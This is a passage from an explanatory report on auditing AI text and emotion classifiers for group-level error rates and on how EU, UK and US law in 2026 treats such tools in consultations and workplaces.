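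Courts can also direct attention to the flagged cases. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The court required people to review each positive match individually to find false positives and prevent discrimination. This review can clear innocent passengers, but it can't show whether the software misses more suspects in one group than in another.

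### Retesting, publishing and appeals

The ministry should rerun the model on its private test sample whenever the vendor updates the model or staff reword the prompt. When the population changes, that sample no longer represents the mail, so people have to label a new one.

Last year's correction may be wrong even if the error rates stay the same. The model understated B's opposition by 12.5 points when 70% of the group was opposed. If only 40% oppose the next proposal, a model with the same TPR and FPR will understate opposition by five points. Adding 12.5 points again would turn a reported 35% into 47.5%, when the true figure is 40%.

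The ministry should publish the TPR and FPR for each group, along with each rate's confidence interval and the number of texts it is based on, and describe who supplied the reference labels. Outsiders could then repeat the calculations in this section. The ministry should also list the groups it didn't test, because readers may otherwise assume that the scores have no problems for those groups.

People can contest a label only if they know about it. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. Government Executive reports that this became public through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. A ministry could tell respondents their label at little cost by adding a line to its acknowledgement email, such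 as "We have recorded your response as opposing the proposal. Reply if this is wrong." An employer could show workers the transcript and label of a call, and have someone who hasn't seen the label review the transcript.

Appeals don't measure error rates, though. People who distrust the ministry or find its emails hard to read may not reply, so a group with many wrong labels could still send few appeals.

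### The law in December 2026

#### European Union

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Enforcement of the Act's prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The wording of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. However, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Under the guidelines, for example, the ban covers inferring emotion from someone's keystrokes but not sentiment analysis of a written article.

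A call centre that tracks its workers' anger through their voices therefore breaks the law. The Commission's reasoning suggests that the ban doesn't apply if the call centre scores only the words in a transcript, but a court might disagree, since the words came from a voice recording and the guidelines don't bind courts. The exceptions are narrow. An employer may use emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the worker's position, but not to detect burnout or depression.

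Tracking customers' emotions by voice is legal, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class it as high-risk, even when a call centre only wants satisfaction statistics. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, whether or not it uses biometric data. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* interprets the draft to mean that a system can remain high-risk if managers systematically rely on its scores, even though a person formally decides. A tool that only counts support in a consultation doesn't clearly fit any use on the list.

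The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies the duties for high-risk systems to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the duties begin have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private call centre could therefore keep using an older scoring tool for years without meeting the new requirements.

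The same regulation makes it easier to measure error by group. Organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. They must protect the data and later delete it. But under the regulation, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

#### United Kingdom

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they carry out their functions. It covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. The duty concerns how an authority reaches a decision, so it doesn't set a maximum gap in error rates between groups.

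Even so, the duty can require an authority to investigate possible bias. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached the duty because it hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased, and the manufacturer's commercial secrecy didn't excuse the force. On that reasoning, a ministry that buys a stance classifier can't rely on the vendor's assurance alone that it is fair.

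The duty doesn't cover an ordinary private employer, but the Act's rules on indirect discrimination do. If a scoring system puts workers who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to show that using the system is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

#### United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make an employer liable for disparate impact without proof of intent. It applies only to employment, so it protects the call-centre worker but not someone who comments on a proposed rule.

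The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

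Title VII is still in force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law. The government now objects to the pressure that led many employers to test for bias, but workers can still sue over the bias that a test would have found.

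Some states and cities have gone the other way:

- An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on decisions such as promotion, discipline and terms of employment. They must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes.
- Under California regulations that took effect in October 2025, evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case about an automated system.
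- New York City requires a yearly independent audit of many automated hiring and promotion tools, with published results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit compares how often each group is selected or scores highly, so it can't separate a real difference between groups from an error by the tool.

Federal agencies also have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that proposes a rule must consider the relevant comments, answer the significant ones and give a reasoned explanation of its decision. A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules agencies made with the help of AI. One difficulty is that people generally can't trace how current models reach their conclusions.

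The risk depends on what the agency does with the labels. An agency doesn't need to count supporters and opponents, because rulemaking isn't a vote, and a wrong count may matter little if officials ignore it. If they cite the count as a reason for the rule, they have to defend its error rates as part of their reasoning. The agency probably runs a greater risk if a wrong label hides a significant objection, because it may then fail to answer that objection.

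### Whether to forbid some uses

Strict rules have drawbacks. Software can sort a hundred thousand comments that an agency might otherwise sample thinly or read in a hurry, and Coglianese told the July panel that such tools do the job "rather effectively". The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because compliance was harder than expected. David Walton, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that companies that avoid AI will fall behind their competitors, although he also wants safeguards.

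People who label text are biased too. Human readers misjudged men's emotions more often than women's, and annotators have been more likely to call tweets offensive when they are in African American English. If a ministry rejects a model over a five-point gap and then sends the letters to contractors whose gap nobody has measured, it may end up with worse totals. A fair comparison would have the model and the people who would otherwise do the work label the same sample.

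However, different human readers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while one model can repeat the same mistake across every letter. Lauren Hicks, another employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that AI trained on biased appraisals may reproduce the bias more consistently than a human would. Consistent errors are easier to measure and correct in a total, but correcting the total doesn't help a worker who gets the same wrong score every month.

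The case for prohibition rests on more than accuracy. The AI Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion inference and its intrusion on privacy and dignity where one side has much more power. Workers usually can't refuse monitoring without risking their jobs, and even a perfectly accurate system would pressure them to sound cheerful all day. The economist Ben Zipperer told the July panel that public bodies face less pressure than companies to fix a bad system because they have no sales to lose.

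These arguments are strongest when an emotion score affects one person's pay, discipline or job. They apply to a transcript almost as much as to a voice, so by covering only biometric data, the EU ban misses much of the harm it is meant to prevent. The arguments are much weaker for a corrected consultation total. Banning the model there would not protect anyone's pay, and the ministry would need to have people label about 2,000 letters from each group instead of 800 to learn the same thing.
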